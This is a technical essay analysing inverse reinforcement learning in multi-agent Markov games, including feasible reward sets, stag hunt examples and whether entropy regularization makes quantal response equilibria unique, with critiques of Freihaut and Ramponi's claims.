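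Under these rewards, an agent whose partner chooses a₁ is indifferent between her two actions, now and later, so the observed behaviour is an equilibrium and the reward profile is feasible. The two mismatches are also equilibria. If the learning algorithm finds one of them, the agents get 0 for ever under the true rewards. When agent 1 has chosen a₁ and agent 2 a₂, either of them could switch, collect 2 at once and then 1 per step, for a total of

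2 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1 + 1/(1 − γ).

In the opposite mismatch, the first reward is 3 and the total is 2 + 1/(1 − γ). The gaps for the two mismatches are 11 and 12 with γ = 0.9, and 101 and 102 with γ = 0.99. If the algorithm is equally likely to find any of the three pure equilibria, the average gap at γ = 0.9 is (0 + 11 + 12)/3 ≈ 7.7. Freihaut and Ramponi's lower bound for this average is 2/(3(1 − γ)), which is about 6.7 at γ = 0.9.

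No gap can grow faster than this as γ approaches 1. If every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, every value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so two values differ by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). In the worst case, knowing that a reward is in the feasible set therefore gives no better guarantee, up to a constant factor, than knowing nothing about it.

The proposition is stated more strongly, as a result that every algorithm returning a non-constant feasible reward fails in some game. The proof, however, assumes that the algorithm has returned the reward profile above, and another feasible choice avoids the problem in this game. If the algorithm instead gives each agent a reward of 1 for her observed action in the starting state and 0 for everything else, then both agents choosing a₁ is the only equilibrium there, and agents trained on this reward have a gap of 0. The proof therefore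 shows that some feasible rewards fail badly, which is enough to establish that the set as a whole is too permissive.

Freihaut and Ramponi suggest, as future work, an algorithm that guarantees the observed equilibrium is the only one under the recovered reward. For a pure equilibrium, rewarding agents for the actions they were seen to take already does this. A unique equilibrium makes the trained agents predictable, but it doesn't make the reward correct. This reward contains nothing beyond the observed policy, so if someone changed the environment to make a₂ the sensible choice, agents trained on it would still choose a₁.

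### Two experiments

Freihaut and Ramponi test the failure in the game from their proof, which they call the stag hunt Markov game. In each of 10,000 runs, they compute a Nash equilibrium for the starting state, use an inverse algorithm to pick a reward under which that equilibrium is feasible, and compute the equilibria under the recovered reward. They compare these with the equilibria of the original game, pick one recovered equilibrium at random, and calculate how much an agent could gain by deviating from it under the true rewards. They then average the results over all runs. The recovered rewards allowed new equilibria from which agents could gain by deviating in the original game.

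How often this happens must depend on how the algorithm picks a reward, and the appendix allows any algorithm that makes the observed equilibrium feasible. For example, a simple rule for the daily stag hunt with payoffs (3, 0, 0, 1) is to draw each hunter's four payoffs at random between −1 and 1 and keep only feasible draws. If the observer saw both hunters hunt stag, the draws must satisfy A ≥ B, and D exceeds C half the time for each hunter. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium only if D exceeds C for both, which happens a quarter of the time. There is then also a mixed equilibrium, whose probabilities almost never equal the true 1/4. So the average number of new equilibria is 1/4, and all of them are mixed.

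If the observer saw the mixed equilibrium instead, each hunter's draws must satisfy A − B = 3(D − C), and the two differences are as likely to be negative as positive. A quarter of the time they are negative for both hunters, which makes the two mismatches new pure equilibria. An algorithm that picks at random among the three equilibria then picks a mismatch with probability 2/3. The gap is 30 when it does and 0 in all other cases. The average gap is therefore 1/4 × 2/3 × 30 = 5, or half of 1/(1 − γ), even without a tie or an unlucky algorithm.

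The second experiment tests whether a recovered reward is still useful when the environment changes. Two agents move on a 3 × 3 grid towards different goals, and the demonstrators learn a Nash equilibrium with Nash Q-learning (Hu and Wellman, 2003). Freihaut and Ramponi compare the Nash gaps of two methods. One estimates the feasible set from samples, picks a reward from it and trains new agents on that reward. The other, behaviour cloning, copies the demonstrators' action in each state. The comparison covers the original grid, a grid where moving up from certain squares succeeds only half the time, and a grid with an obstacle that bounces agents back.

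Behaviour cloning could do better than the recovered reward in the original grid when samples were few, but the recovered reward did better in the changed grids, especially with more samples. Behaviour cloning still performed reasonably when moves could fail. With the obstacle, however, agent 1 never reached its goal under the copied policy, and the gap was at its maximum.

This result is compatible with the proposition because the experiment selects a particular kind of feasible reward. Its algorithm starts from a random reward and looks for a nearby feasible one that makes the observed actions better than any single agent's deviation by as wide a margin as possible. This margin rules out the ties the proof relies on. It doesn't constrain joint deviations by two agents, so in a stag hunt it would leave C and D to the random draw, and both hunting hare could still be an equilibrium. Freihaut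 and Ramponi present the grid as a simple environment in which one pure equilibrium is enough for good performance, not as evidence that it is enough in general. Copying is also easy to beat once an obstacle blocks the demonstrated path.

### Requiring every equilibrium to survive

If one equilibrium constrains the reward too little, we can use all of them. Freihaut and Ramponi define a second feasible set, which contains the rewards under which every Nash equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. A reward in this set must satisfy the conditions that each equilibrium imposes.

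The inequality in the definition has to be ≥. As printed, the definition requires each agent's equilibrium value to be strictly greater than her value under every policy πᵢ, including the equilibrium policy itself, so the set is empty. Excluding that policy doesn't help much, because in a mixed equilibrium an agent is indifferent between the actions she plays, and even in a pure one she can change her action in a state that play never reaches without affecting her value at the start. The preprint that Freihaut and Ramponi posted in February 2025 also has the strict sign in the definition for a single equilibrium. The conference version corrects that definition but not this one.

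With the weak inequality, the stag hunt shows how much the other equilibria add. The conditions for one hunter are:

| Equilibria the observer knows | Condition on the payoffs | Shape in the plane of A − B and D − C |
|---|---|---|
| Both stag | A ≥ B | half-plane |
| Both hare | D ≥ C | half-plane |
| Both of these | A ≥ B and D ≥ C | quarter-plane |
| The mixed one | A − B = 3(D − C) | line |
| All three | A − B = 3(D − C) ≥ 0 | half-line |

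Knowing that both hunting hare is an equilibrium excludes the two altered games, since D is below C in each. Knowing all three equilibria fixes A − B and D − C up to a common scale. The mixed equilibrium is the most informative, because it determines their ratio, and either pure equilibrium then determines their sign. But the hunters are also least likely to demonstrate the mixed equilibrium. If a partner strays even slightly from hunting stag one day in four, one of the two actions becomes strictly better, so a small disturbance drives the pair away from it.

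The feasible set for a single observed equilibrium depends only on the observed policies, so it is the same whether or not the game has other equilibria. Observing the others would add conditions on the rewards, so an observer who sees every equilibrium of a game with many can learn a great deal about them.

Consider two agents with ten actions each, who get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Any non-empty group of actions gives an equilibrium, in which both agents mix evenly over that group, and there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such groups. Write R(i, j) for agent 1's payoff from i against j. When both agents mix over actions 1 and 2, agent 1 must be indifferent between them:

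R(1,1) + R(1,2) = R(2,1) + R(2,2).

When the agents mix over 1, 2 and 3, the condition is the same with R(1,3) added on the left and R(2,3) on the right. Subtracting the first equation from this one gives R(1,3) = R(2,3). The same argument works for any three actions, so agent 1 must get the same payoff from every action that fails to match a given action of agent 2. The first equation then implies that the extra payoff for matching is the same for actions 1 and 2, and likewise for every other pair. The 1,023 equilibria thus determine agent 1's payoffs up to scale and the harmless constants, whereas a single equilibrium in which she plays all ten actions leaves 81 of the 90 strategic dimensions undetermined.

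At the other extreme, if the true game has only one equilibrium, the new definition gives the same set as the old one. In the game without hares, both hunting stag is the only equilibrium, so the ordinary stag hunt payoffs remain feasible and agents trained on them may still learn to hunt hare. The new definition requires every equilibrium of the true game to be an equilibrium of the recovered game, but it allows the recovered game to have others. Preventing false equilibria would require ruling those out too.

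The larger practical problem is obtaining the list of equilibria. An observer can't compute the equilibria of the true game because she doesn't know its rewards. Even if she did, computing them would be intractable in general, and Freihaut and Ramponi concede for this reason that their definition doesn't fully solve the problem. Given the list, she could test a candidate reward by checking linear inequalities, but the list could be very long. With 20 actions instead of ten, the matching game has 1,048,575 equilibria. She could instead watch the agents play several equilibria, which Freihaut and Ramponi describe as potentially restrictive in practice.

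### Recordings that pool several equilibria

A recording may contain more than one equilibrium without the observer knowing it. Suppose she pools the data from a hundred pairs of hunters, of which fifty pairs have settled on stag and fifty on hare. Each hunter then appears to hunt stag half the time, and the joint frequencies are the same as those of the pair in the previous section who looked at the sky each morning. Assuming independent choices again excludes the true payoffs from the feasible set, while treating the joint frequencies as a correlated equilibrium keeps them in it.

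In a one-shot game, this second reading keeps the true rewards in the set whenever every group in the recording plays some Nash equilibrium of the same game. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities p of the joint actions, and every Nash equilibrium satisfies them, so any weighted average of Nash equilibria does too.

But pooling does lose information. Suppose a third of the pairs have settled on stag, a third on hare, and a third mix, with each hunter hunting stag a quarter of the time. The pooled frequencies are:

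- both stag: 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/16 = 17/48
- both hare: 1/3 + 1/3 × 9/16 = 25/48
- each of the two mismatches: 1/3 × 3/16 = 3/48

When a hunter hunts stag, her partner is hunting stag in 17 cases out of 20, so the correlated equilibrium condition is 17(A − B) ≥ 3(D − C). When she hunts hare, her partner is hunting hare in 25 cases out of 28, so the condition is 25(D − C) ≥ 3(A − B). Together, these conditions allow A − B to be anywhere from about 0.18 to 8.3 times D − C. An observer who knew which pairs were playing the same equilibrium would have found the exact ratio, 3.

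In a Markov game, keeping the joint frequencies in each state isn't enough. Suppose hunter 1 first chooses between staying at home, which gives her a reward of 2 and ends the game, and going out, after which the two play the stag hunt once the next day. With γ = 0.9, going out is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to her if they would hunt stag and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if they would hunt hare. So in one equilibrium she goes out and they hunt stag, and in another she stays at home because they would hunt hare.

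If the observer pools equal numbers of both kinds of pair, hunter 1 goes out half the time, and every pair that goes out hunts stag. Taken state by state, the data look like those of a hunter who sometimes takes 2 when she could get 2.7, which no equilibrium allows under the true payoffs. The observer would therefore exclude the true rewards, even if she allowed the agents to correlate their actions within each state. A difference between pairs that lasts for the whole game explains the data. The observer can see it only if she keeps each pair's run together and allows pairs to have different expectations about a stag hunt that some of them never reach.

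Economists who study competition between firms have long worked with pooled data of this kind, since they usually observe each of many markets only once and don't know which equilibrium each market is in. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) considers two firms deciding whether to enter a market. Sometimes either firm could make a profit alone but both together would lose money, so theory predicts that one firm will enter but not which one. Tamer bounds the probability of each outcome without assuming a selection rule, such as that the more profitable firm enters. The probability of an outcome is at least the probability that it is the only equilibrium, and at most the probability that it is an equilibrium. The parameter values that satisfy these bounds form the identified set. *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*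 (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) applies this approach to airlines' decisions about which routes to serve.

In the stag hunt, let A = 3 and B = C = 0, and let D, the value of a hare, vary from day to day, visible to the hunters but not to the observer. Suppose the hunters always play a pure equilibrium, and both hunt hare on 40% of days. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium every day, but both hunting hare is one only when D ≥ 0. The observer can therefore conclude only that D ≥ 0 on at least 40% of days.

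With a selection rule she would get a sharper answer, but the answer would depend on the rule, and the recording fits at least two. If she assumes the hunters choose whichever equilibrium is better for them, hares must be worth at least 3 on 40% of days. If she assumes they hunt hare whenever that is an equilibrium, hares are worth at least 0 on 40% of days and less than 0 on the rest.

Like the identified set, the feasible reward set doesn't depend on a guess about how agents choose among equilibria. This keeps a wrong guess from distorting the inference, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity when someone uses the set. To predict what agents will do in a new environment, an analyst has to consider every reward in the set and every equilibrium under each, so the prediction is a range of behaviours. To train agents, a designer has to pick one reward, and the training algorithm will settle on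 one equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi try to address this by having the observer assume that agents also receive an entropy bonus, which is meant to leave each game with a single equilibrium.

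## Quantal response equilibrium and when entropy regularization makes it unique

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. A hunter who always hunts stag has entropy 0, and one who flips a coin has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two actions. Entropy regularization adds entropy, weighted by the temperature λ, to each agent's objective, which rewards randomizing for its own sake.

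### The logit response

Suppose the other agents' policies are fixed, so agent i's actions have average rewards R̄(a). In a one-shot game she chooses her policy π to maximize

Σ π(a) R̄(a) + λH(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

Moving a little probability from action a′ to action a changes this objective in proportion to

[R̄(a) − λ log π(a)] − [R̄(a′) − λ log π(a′)].

At the maximum, no such move helps, so the expression is zero for every pair of actions. This means that log(π(a)/π(a′)) = (R̄(a) − R̄(a′))/λ, and therefore

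π(a) = exp(R̄(a)/λ) / Σ exp(R̄(a′)/λ), summing over all her actions a′.

This formula, the logit response, gives every action positive probability. Because −λ log π(a) grows without limit as π(a) falls to 0, giving an unused action a little probability always raises the regularized payoff. The probabilities depend only on the payoff differences relative to λ. If a hunter's partner always hunts stag, her payoff from hunting stag is 3 higher than from hunting hare. She then hunts stag 57% of the time at λ = 10 and 95% of the time at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.2 she hunts hare about three times in ten million.

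The logit response is also the only maximizer. Call it σ. Taking logarithms in the formula gives R̄(a) = λ log σ(a) + λ log Σ exp(R̄(a′)/λ), and substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ log Σ exp(R̄(a′)/λ) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/σ(a)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and σ, which is 0 when π = σ and positive otherwise, so every other policy does worse than σ for any λ > 0. If her partner hunts stag a quarter of the time, a hunter without the bonus does equally well with any mix of stag and hare, but the bonus makes an even mix her only best response.

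### The equilibrium as a fixed point

In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent plays the logit response to the policies that the others actually follow. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995. *Discrete Games in Endogenous Networks* (2017) describes it as a fixed point of smoothed best responses, just as a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of exact best responses. The logit formula is one way to smooth best responses.

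At least one quantal response equilibrium always exists. The logit responses together define a continuous map from joint policies to joint policies, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem some joint policy maps to itself. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the concept equivalently, as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each agent's objective includes the entropy bonus.

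A quantal response equilibrium is also an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. If an agent with m actions switched to her best action, she would lose her entropy bonus, which is at most λ log m. Since she prefers not to switch, switching would gain her at most λ log m in reward. In the daily stag hunt at λ = 0.2, this bound is 0.14 per day.

For a Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi add the bonus at every step. Agent i's regularized value is

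Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − λ log πᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ | sₜ)) ], starting in s,

where −log πᵢ averages to the entropy of her policy in each state. The value of a joint action is Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′). (Their definition omits γ here, but their later equations include it.) Averaging Qᵢ over the others' actions gives Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), and the equilibrium policy is πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∝ exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)/λ).

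In a Markov game, the response to fixed opponents is also unique. The optimal value satisfies V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q̄(s, a)/λ). If we change V by at most c in every state, Q̄ and the right-hand side each change by at most γc. Since γ < 1, two solutions must be equal, and this single solution determines the policy.

Entropy regularization gives each agent a unique best response to the other agents' policies. This doesn't guarantee a unique joint equilibrium, because each agent's response changes when another agent's policy does. In *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), which studies games with very many agents, the regularized response is unique, but the equilibrium is unique only when the regularization is strong enough.

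### Agents with opposed interests

In two-player zero-sum games, the joint equilibrium is unique at every temperature above 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a small example in which the row agent's payoffs are 2 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second, and the column agent's payoffs are the negatives of these. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column agents play their first actions. The row agent's first action pays 5q − 2 more than her second, and the column agent's first pays 2 − 5p more than hers. At λ = 1 the equilibrium conditions are therefore

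log(p/(1 − p)) = 5q − 2 and log(q/(1 − q)) = 2 − 5p.

The first curve rises, because the row agent plays her first action more often when the column agent does. The second falls. A rising and a falling curve cross at most once, here at p ≈ 0.49 and q ≈ 0.39. (The Nash equilibrium has p = q = 0.4.)

For any number of actions, suppose a zero-sum game had two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Let M be agent 1's payoff matrix. The logit formula makes her average reward for action a equal to λ log x(a) plus a constant in the first equilibrium, and λ log x′(a) plus another constant in the second. Subtract one from the other, multiply by x(a) − x′(a) and sum over her actions. The constants drop out, because x and x′ both sum to 1, and this leaves

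(x − x′)·M(y − y′) = λ Σ (x(a) − x′(a)) (log x(a) − log x′(a)).

The right side is positive unless x = x′, because the two factors in each term have the same sign. The same steps for agent 2, whose payoffs are −M, give

−(x − x′)·M(y − y′) = λ Σ (y(b) − y′(b)) (log y(b) − log y′(b)).

The left sides add up to 0, so both right sides must be 0 and the two equilibria are the same. In the stag hunt, the left sides add up to 8(x − x′)², where x and x′ are now the probabilities of hunting stag. This is positive when x and x′ differ, so it does not rule out a second equilibrium.

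Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove that the quantal response equilibrium is unique in weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. In these games, each agent in a network plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same action against all of them, and the agents' payoffs, multiplied by fixed positive weights, always sum to zero. Such games can have infinitely many Nash equilibria. In one of the paper's experiments, each of seven agents is rewarded for matching the next agent and mismatching the previous one. The agents learn by Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of each action's payoff and choosing actions by the logit formula. Over 100 runs at temperature 0, the even-numbered agents settled on different mixtures each time. When all seven agents had positive temperatures, every run ended at the same equilibrium.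 When only the first three had positive temperatures, agents 4 and 6 still varied from run to run.

Similar results exist for Markov games. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) credits Cen and colleagues with showing that an entropy-regularized two-player zero-sum Markov game has a unique quantal response equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) constructs a unique quantal response equilibrium for networks of agents by working backwards from the last stage.

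The two-player result concerns a single regularized value, which one agent maximizes and the other minimizes. Each agent's entropy therefore raises her own regularized payoff and lowers her opponent's, as in the one-shot formulation in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025). Freihaut and Ramponi's value function includes only the agent's own entropy. This makes no difference in a one-shot game, because an agent cannot affect her opponent's entropy, but in a Markov game it gives two opponents a common interest in reaching states where both can randomize freely.

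Suppose two agents each choose left or right. If they choose the same side, they move permanently to a room where every action has reward 0. Otherwise they move to a room where each agent has one action that gives her a reward of −10 and her opponent +10. The rewards always sum to zero. Let the entropy weight be λ = 1 and the discount factor γ = 0.9. In the first room, both agents choose uniformly at random and each collects an entropy bonus of log 2 per step, for a discounted total of 6.93. In the second room, both almost always avoid the action with reward −10, so they collect almost no bonus. At the start, matching is therefore worth about 0.9 × 6.93 ≈ 6.2 to each agent and mismatching about 0. This coordination game has three equilibria, in which each agent chooses left with probability 0.998, 0.5 or 0.002. If each agent's objective also subtracted her opponent's entropy, both rooms would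 be worth 0, and in the only equilibrium both agents would choose left with probability 0.5.

### The stag hunt with an entropy bonus

In the stag hunt with payoffs (3, 0, 0, 1), stag pays 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 more than hare to a hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability q. The more one hunter hunts stag, the more the other does. This rules out equilibria in which they behave differently: the one who hunted stag less often would be facing the keener partner, and so would hunt it more often. Both therefore hunt stag with the same probability x, and

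λ log(x/(1 − x)) = 4x − 1.

| λ | Probability of hunting stag in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.008, 0.17 and almost 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.03, 0.13 and almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.62 |

At λ = 0.2, for example, the middle solution satisfies log(0.171/0.829) ≈ −1.58 and (4 × 0.171 − 1)/0.2 = −1.58. As λ rises, the two lower equilibria approach each other until they meet and vanish. There the curve and the straight line touch, so their slopes are equal: λ/(x(1 − x)) = 4. Substituting λ = 4x(1 − x) into the equilibrium equation gives x ≈ 0.075 and λ ≈ 0.279. The game has three equilibria below this temperature and one above it. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive the general form of this threshold for symmetric equilibria in games with two actions.

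Here, the equilibrium that survives is the one both hunters prefer, but that isn't always so. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies a stag hunt that pays 3 each for hunting stag together, 1.5 each for hunting hare together, 2 for hunting hare alone and 0 for hunting stag alone. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than 60% of the time. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.36 for the entropy weight, and just above it the only equilibrium has both hunters hunting hare 98% of the time.

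In Leonardos and Piliouras's simulation of a stag hunt, the hunters start close to hunting stag together. Their temperatures rise for a while, and they switch to hare when the stag equilibrium disappears. They keep hunting hare after the temperatures return to 0. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a period of exploration like this can raise or lower the agents' long-run payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

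Potential functions explain why coordination games tend to have several equilibria. The stag hunt is a potential game, meaning that a single function, the potential, tracks what any agent gains by switching actions. With regularization, the equilibria are the stationary points of the potential plus λ times the agents' total entropy. The potential of a stag hunt has one peak at each pure equilibrium, while entropy has a single peak, where everyone plays uniformly. Their weighted sum has a single peak only when λ is large.

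All this assumes a common temperature. Kianercy and Galstyan find that if the agents' temperatures differ, there can be several quantal response equilibria even when the game has only one Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose hunter 1 has the payoffs (3, 0, 1, 0), from the game with no hares left, so stag is always better for her. Hunter 2 has the payoffs (1, 0, 0, 3), so she prefers stag only if hunter 1 hunts it more than 75% of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to hunt stag.

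Now suppose hunter 1 has a temperature of 2 and hunter 2 has a temperature of 0.05. If hunter 2 hunts hare, hunter 1 hunts stag 62% of the time, which is not often enough to make hunter 2 switch. If hunter 2 hunts stag, hunter 1 does so 82% of the time, which is often enough to keep hunter 2 hunting stag. Both are equilibria (up to hunter 2's rare mistakes), and there is a third in between. Adding entropy has therefore created multiple equilibria, although it was supposed to make the equilibrium unique. The February 2025 preprint by Freihaut and Ramponi is vulnerable to this problem because it gives agent 1 a separate temperature, λ₁.

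### A temperature high enough for any game

*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for uniqueness in every one-shot game. Let δ be the most that any one agent can change another agent's reward for a given action by switching her own. With n agents, the quantal response equilibrium is unique if every agent's temperature is above δ(n − 1). In the stag hunt, a hunter who hunts stag gets 3 or 0 depending on her partner, so δ = 3 and the condition requires a temperature λ above 3, which is about eleven times the true threshold.

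A more elementary argument halves this bound. The distance between two policies is how much probability has to be moved to turn one into the other. Suppose each of the other agents' policies changes by at most d.

1. Agent i's average reward for any action changes by at most (n − 1)δd, so the difference between two of her actions changes by at most 2(n − 1)δd.
2. If the differences between her actions change by at most c, her logit response moves by at most c/(4λ). (With two actions, 1/(4λ) is the steepest slope of the logit curve.)
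3. Her policy therefore moves by at most (n − 1)δd/(2λ), which is less than d if λ > (n − 1)δ/2.

The distance between two different equilibria would then have to be smaller than itself, so there can only be one equilibrium. This bound is exact for two agents who each get 2 for making the same choice and 0 otherwise. It guarantees a unique equilibrium when λ > 1, and Kianercy and Galstyan's formula gives three equilibria whenever λ < 1.

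Sun and colleagues need a much higher temperature to guarantee that agents who learn independently reach an equilibrium. With rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem requires λ to be more than twice the total number of actions across all agents. In their experiment, three agents with 3, 4 and 5 actions have random rewards, so the condition is λ > 24. Learning failed to converge with little or no regularization and converged quickly once λ was large enough. But at λ = 24, an agent's most likely action is at most about 4% more likely than its least likely one, since e^(1/24) ≈ 1.04, so agents play almost uniformly and barely respond to their rewards.

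The elementary argument also extends to Markov games with Freihaut and Ramponi's value function. Suppose rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax and each agent has the same number of actions in every state. An agent can always collect the largest possible entropy bonus by playing uniformly, so her values in different states differ by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). Counting both the immediate reward and the future, another agent's action can therefore change what hers is worth by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). This quantity replaces δ. Since the other agents' policies also matter in all later states, the bound gains another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The equilibrium in policies that depend only on the state is then unique if

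λ > (n − 1) Rmax/(1 − γ)².

With two agents, Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, this means λ > 100. At that temperature, each action is at most about 22% more likely than any other. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating language models, proves a similar criterion for sequential games, requiring the temperature to exceed a measure of how strongly the agents' action values depend on one another. According to the paper, the criterion can be loose, and weakly coupled games need a much lower temperature.

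How much less depends on the game. Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt Markov game, from the proof in the previous section, is demanding. With γ = 0.9, agents 1 and 2 get values of 12 and 11 if both choose a₁, 11 and 12 if both choose a₂, and 0 each if their choices differ. (The entropy bonus in later states is the same in each case and cancels.) If agent 2 chooses a₁ with probability y, agent 1 gains 23y − 11 by choosing a₁ instead of a₂. Likewise, agent 2 gains 23x − 12 if agent 1 chooses a₁ with probability x.

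The logit curves have a slope of at most 23/(4λ), so the equilibrium is unique when λ > 5.75. Just below this threshold, there are three equilibria. At λ = 5, the two agents' probabilities of choosing a₁ are about (0.80, 0.79), (0.51, 0.49) or (0.21, 0.20). With γ = 0.99, the threshold rises to about 51 because future rewards count for ten times as much.

Just above the threshold, each agent chooses between its two actions almost evenly at random, so they mismatch about half the time in a game where matching is nearly all that matters. In the ordinary stag hunt, by contrast, the payoffs for the two ways of matching differed so much that a small λ eliminated the worse equilibrium while the hunters still almost always hunted stag.

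### What survives of the uniqueness claim

Freihaut and Ramponi write in their abstract that entropy-regularized Markov games "yield a unique equilibrium", and they credit Leonardos and colleagues with the idea. The theorem they rely on covers one-shot games whose weighted payoffs sum to zero, but not general-sum games or games with changing states. For arbitrary games, Leonardos and colleagues prove only that a quantal response equilibrium exists. Two of these three researchers had already shown in their 2020 paper that coordination games can have several such equilibria.

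The claim does not hold for all general-sum Markov games at every temperature. The daily stag hunt is a Markov game with one state, and it has three quantal response equilibria at λ = 0.2. The claim does hold if λ is large enough for the given game, or if the game is one-shot and belongs to the zero-sum class. It would also hold for two-player zero-sum Markov games if the value function subtracted the opponent's entropy.

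λ describes how the demonstrators randomize, so neither the observer nor the analyst can choose it to make the claim true. The demonstrators may not randomize enough for the claim to hold.

Inferring rewards from a single observed equilibrium doesn't require the game to have only one equilibrium, though. In every quantal response equilibrium, the logit formula relates each agent's policy to her average rewards given the other agents' observed policies. The derivation requires each agent to have only one response to the others' policies, which is true at every λ above 0.

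When the equilibrium isn't unique, newly trained agents may not behave like the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators hunt stag almost every day at λ = 0.2, and an observer recovers their payoffs and temperature exactly. Two new hunters trained on those payoffs at that temperature may still settle on the equilibrium in which each hunts stag less than 1% of the time. Training them at a temperature above 0.28 avoids this, and in this game they then behave almost like the demonstrators. In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt Markov game, however, the same remedy produces agents who fail to coordinate.

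## The reward set when play is a quantal response equilibrium

An observer who knows the temperature can invert the logit formula to compute payoffs from action probabilities. The feasible set is then smaller than the one a pure Nash equilibrium gives, but it still does not determine most of the reward function.

### Inverting the logit formula

The denominator of the logit formula equals exp(Vᵢ(s)/λ), where Vᵢ(s) is agent i's regularized value. Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ therefore gives Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Vᵢ(s) + λ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s). Since Q̄ᵢ is the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state, this becomes

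R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) Vᵢ(s′) = Vᵢ(s) + λ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) for every state s and every action aᵢ.

The equation for an observed Nash equilibrium has the same left side but Vᵢ(s) − ζᵢ(s, aᵢ) on the right, so −λ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) takes the place of the shortfall ζᵢ(s, aᵢ). In a Nash equilibrium, the shortfall is 0 for the actions an agent plays, and for the others the observer knows only that it isn't negative. In a quantal response equilibrium, the observer can compute the shortfall of every action from how often the agent plays it.

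In the stag hunt with payoffs (3, 0, 0, 1) and λ = 1, both hunters hunt stag 94.06% of the time. On a single day, hunting stag earns 3 × 0.9406 ≈ 2.82 on average and hunting hare earns 0.06. A hunter's regularized value is 2.88, of which 2.66 is expected reward and the rest is entropy bonus. Stag therefore falls short of the value by −log 0.9406 ≈ 0.06, and hare by −log 0.0594 ≈ 2.82. Even the action a hunter plays most often has a small shortfall, because the value includes the entropy bonus.

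Conversely, an observer can pick any function Vᵢ of the state and solve the equation for the average rewards, and the result is feasible. Vᵢ is then the agent's regularized value, just as it was her ordinary value in the Nash case, and the equation makes her policy the logit response to her action values.

An agent's action frequencies in a quantal response equilibrium are evidence about her own rewards, whereas in a mixed Nash equilibrium they are evidence about the other agents' rewards. The partner's policy still gives the weights for the average on the left, but the agent's own policy now determines the right side.

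The jump in the feasible set also disappears. If a hunter whose partner always hunts stag hunts hare one day in a thousand, an observer who assumes logit play concludes that A − B = λ log 999 ≈ 6.9λ, rather than A = B as it would be under Nash play. If the hunter hunts hare one day in a million, A − B ≈ 13.8λ.

But at low temperatures this information is mostly unavailable in practice. At λ = 0.2, a hunter whose partner always hunts stag hunts hare on about three days in ten million. That frequency correctly gives a shortfall of 3, since −0.2 × log(3 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 3, but an observer would wait about 9,000 years on average to see her hunt hare once.

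### The average reward and what it leaves free

Freihaut and Ramponi turn the equation into a formula for individual rewards. For two agents with policies μ and ν, their Lemma 3.6 states that agent 1's reward is feasible if and only if, for some function V of the state,

R(s, a, b) = [λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ ν(b′ | s) R(s, a, b′)] / ν(b | s),

where the last sum runs over agent 2's other actions b′ ≠ b. This is the averaged equation solved for one of its terms. The observer chooses V, then chooses agent 1's rewards for action a against all but one of agent 2's actions, and the equation fixes the last one. Dividing by ν(b | s) is always possible because a logit policy gives every action positive probability. The lemma also avoids the slip in the paper's formula for pure Nash equilibria, because it keeps the average over agent 2's actual play.

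Dividing by ν(b | s) matters when ν(b | s) is small. In the stag hunt at λ = 1, a hunter's partner hunts stag about 16 times as often as hare. Lowering A from 3 to 2 reduces stag's average reward by 0.94, and the observer must raise C from 0 to about 16 to restore it. If she knows that no payoff exceeds 3 in absolute value, she can reject that alternative. The appendix's version of the lemma limits the freely chosen rewards to [−Rmax, Rmax] but not the reward that the formula computes.

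How much freedom remains is easy to count. In each state, agent 1 has |A||B| rewards. The equation imposes |A| equalities, one for each of her actions, and introduces one free number, V(s). With |S| states, the feasible set has dimension

|S| (|A||B| − |A| + 1).

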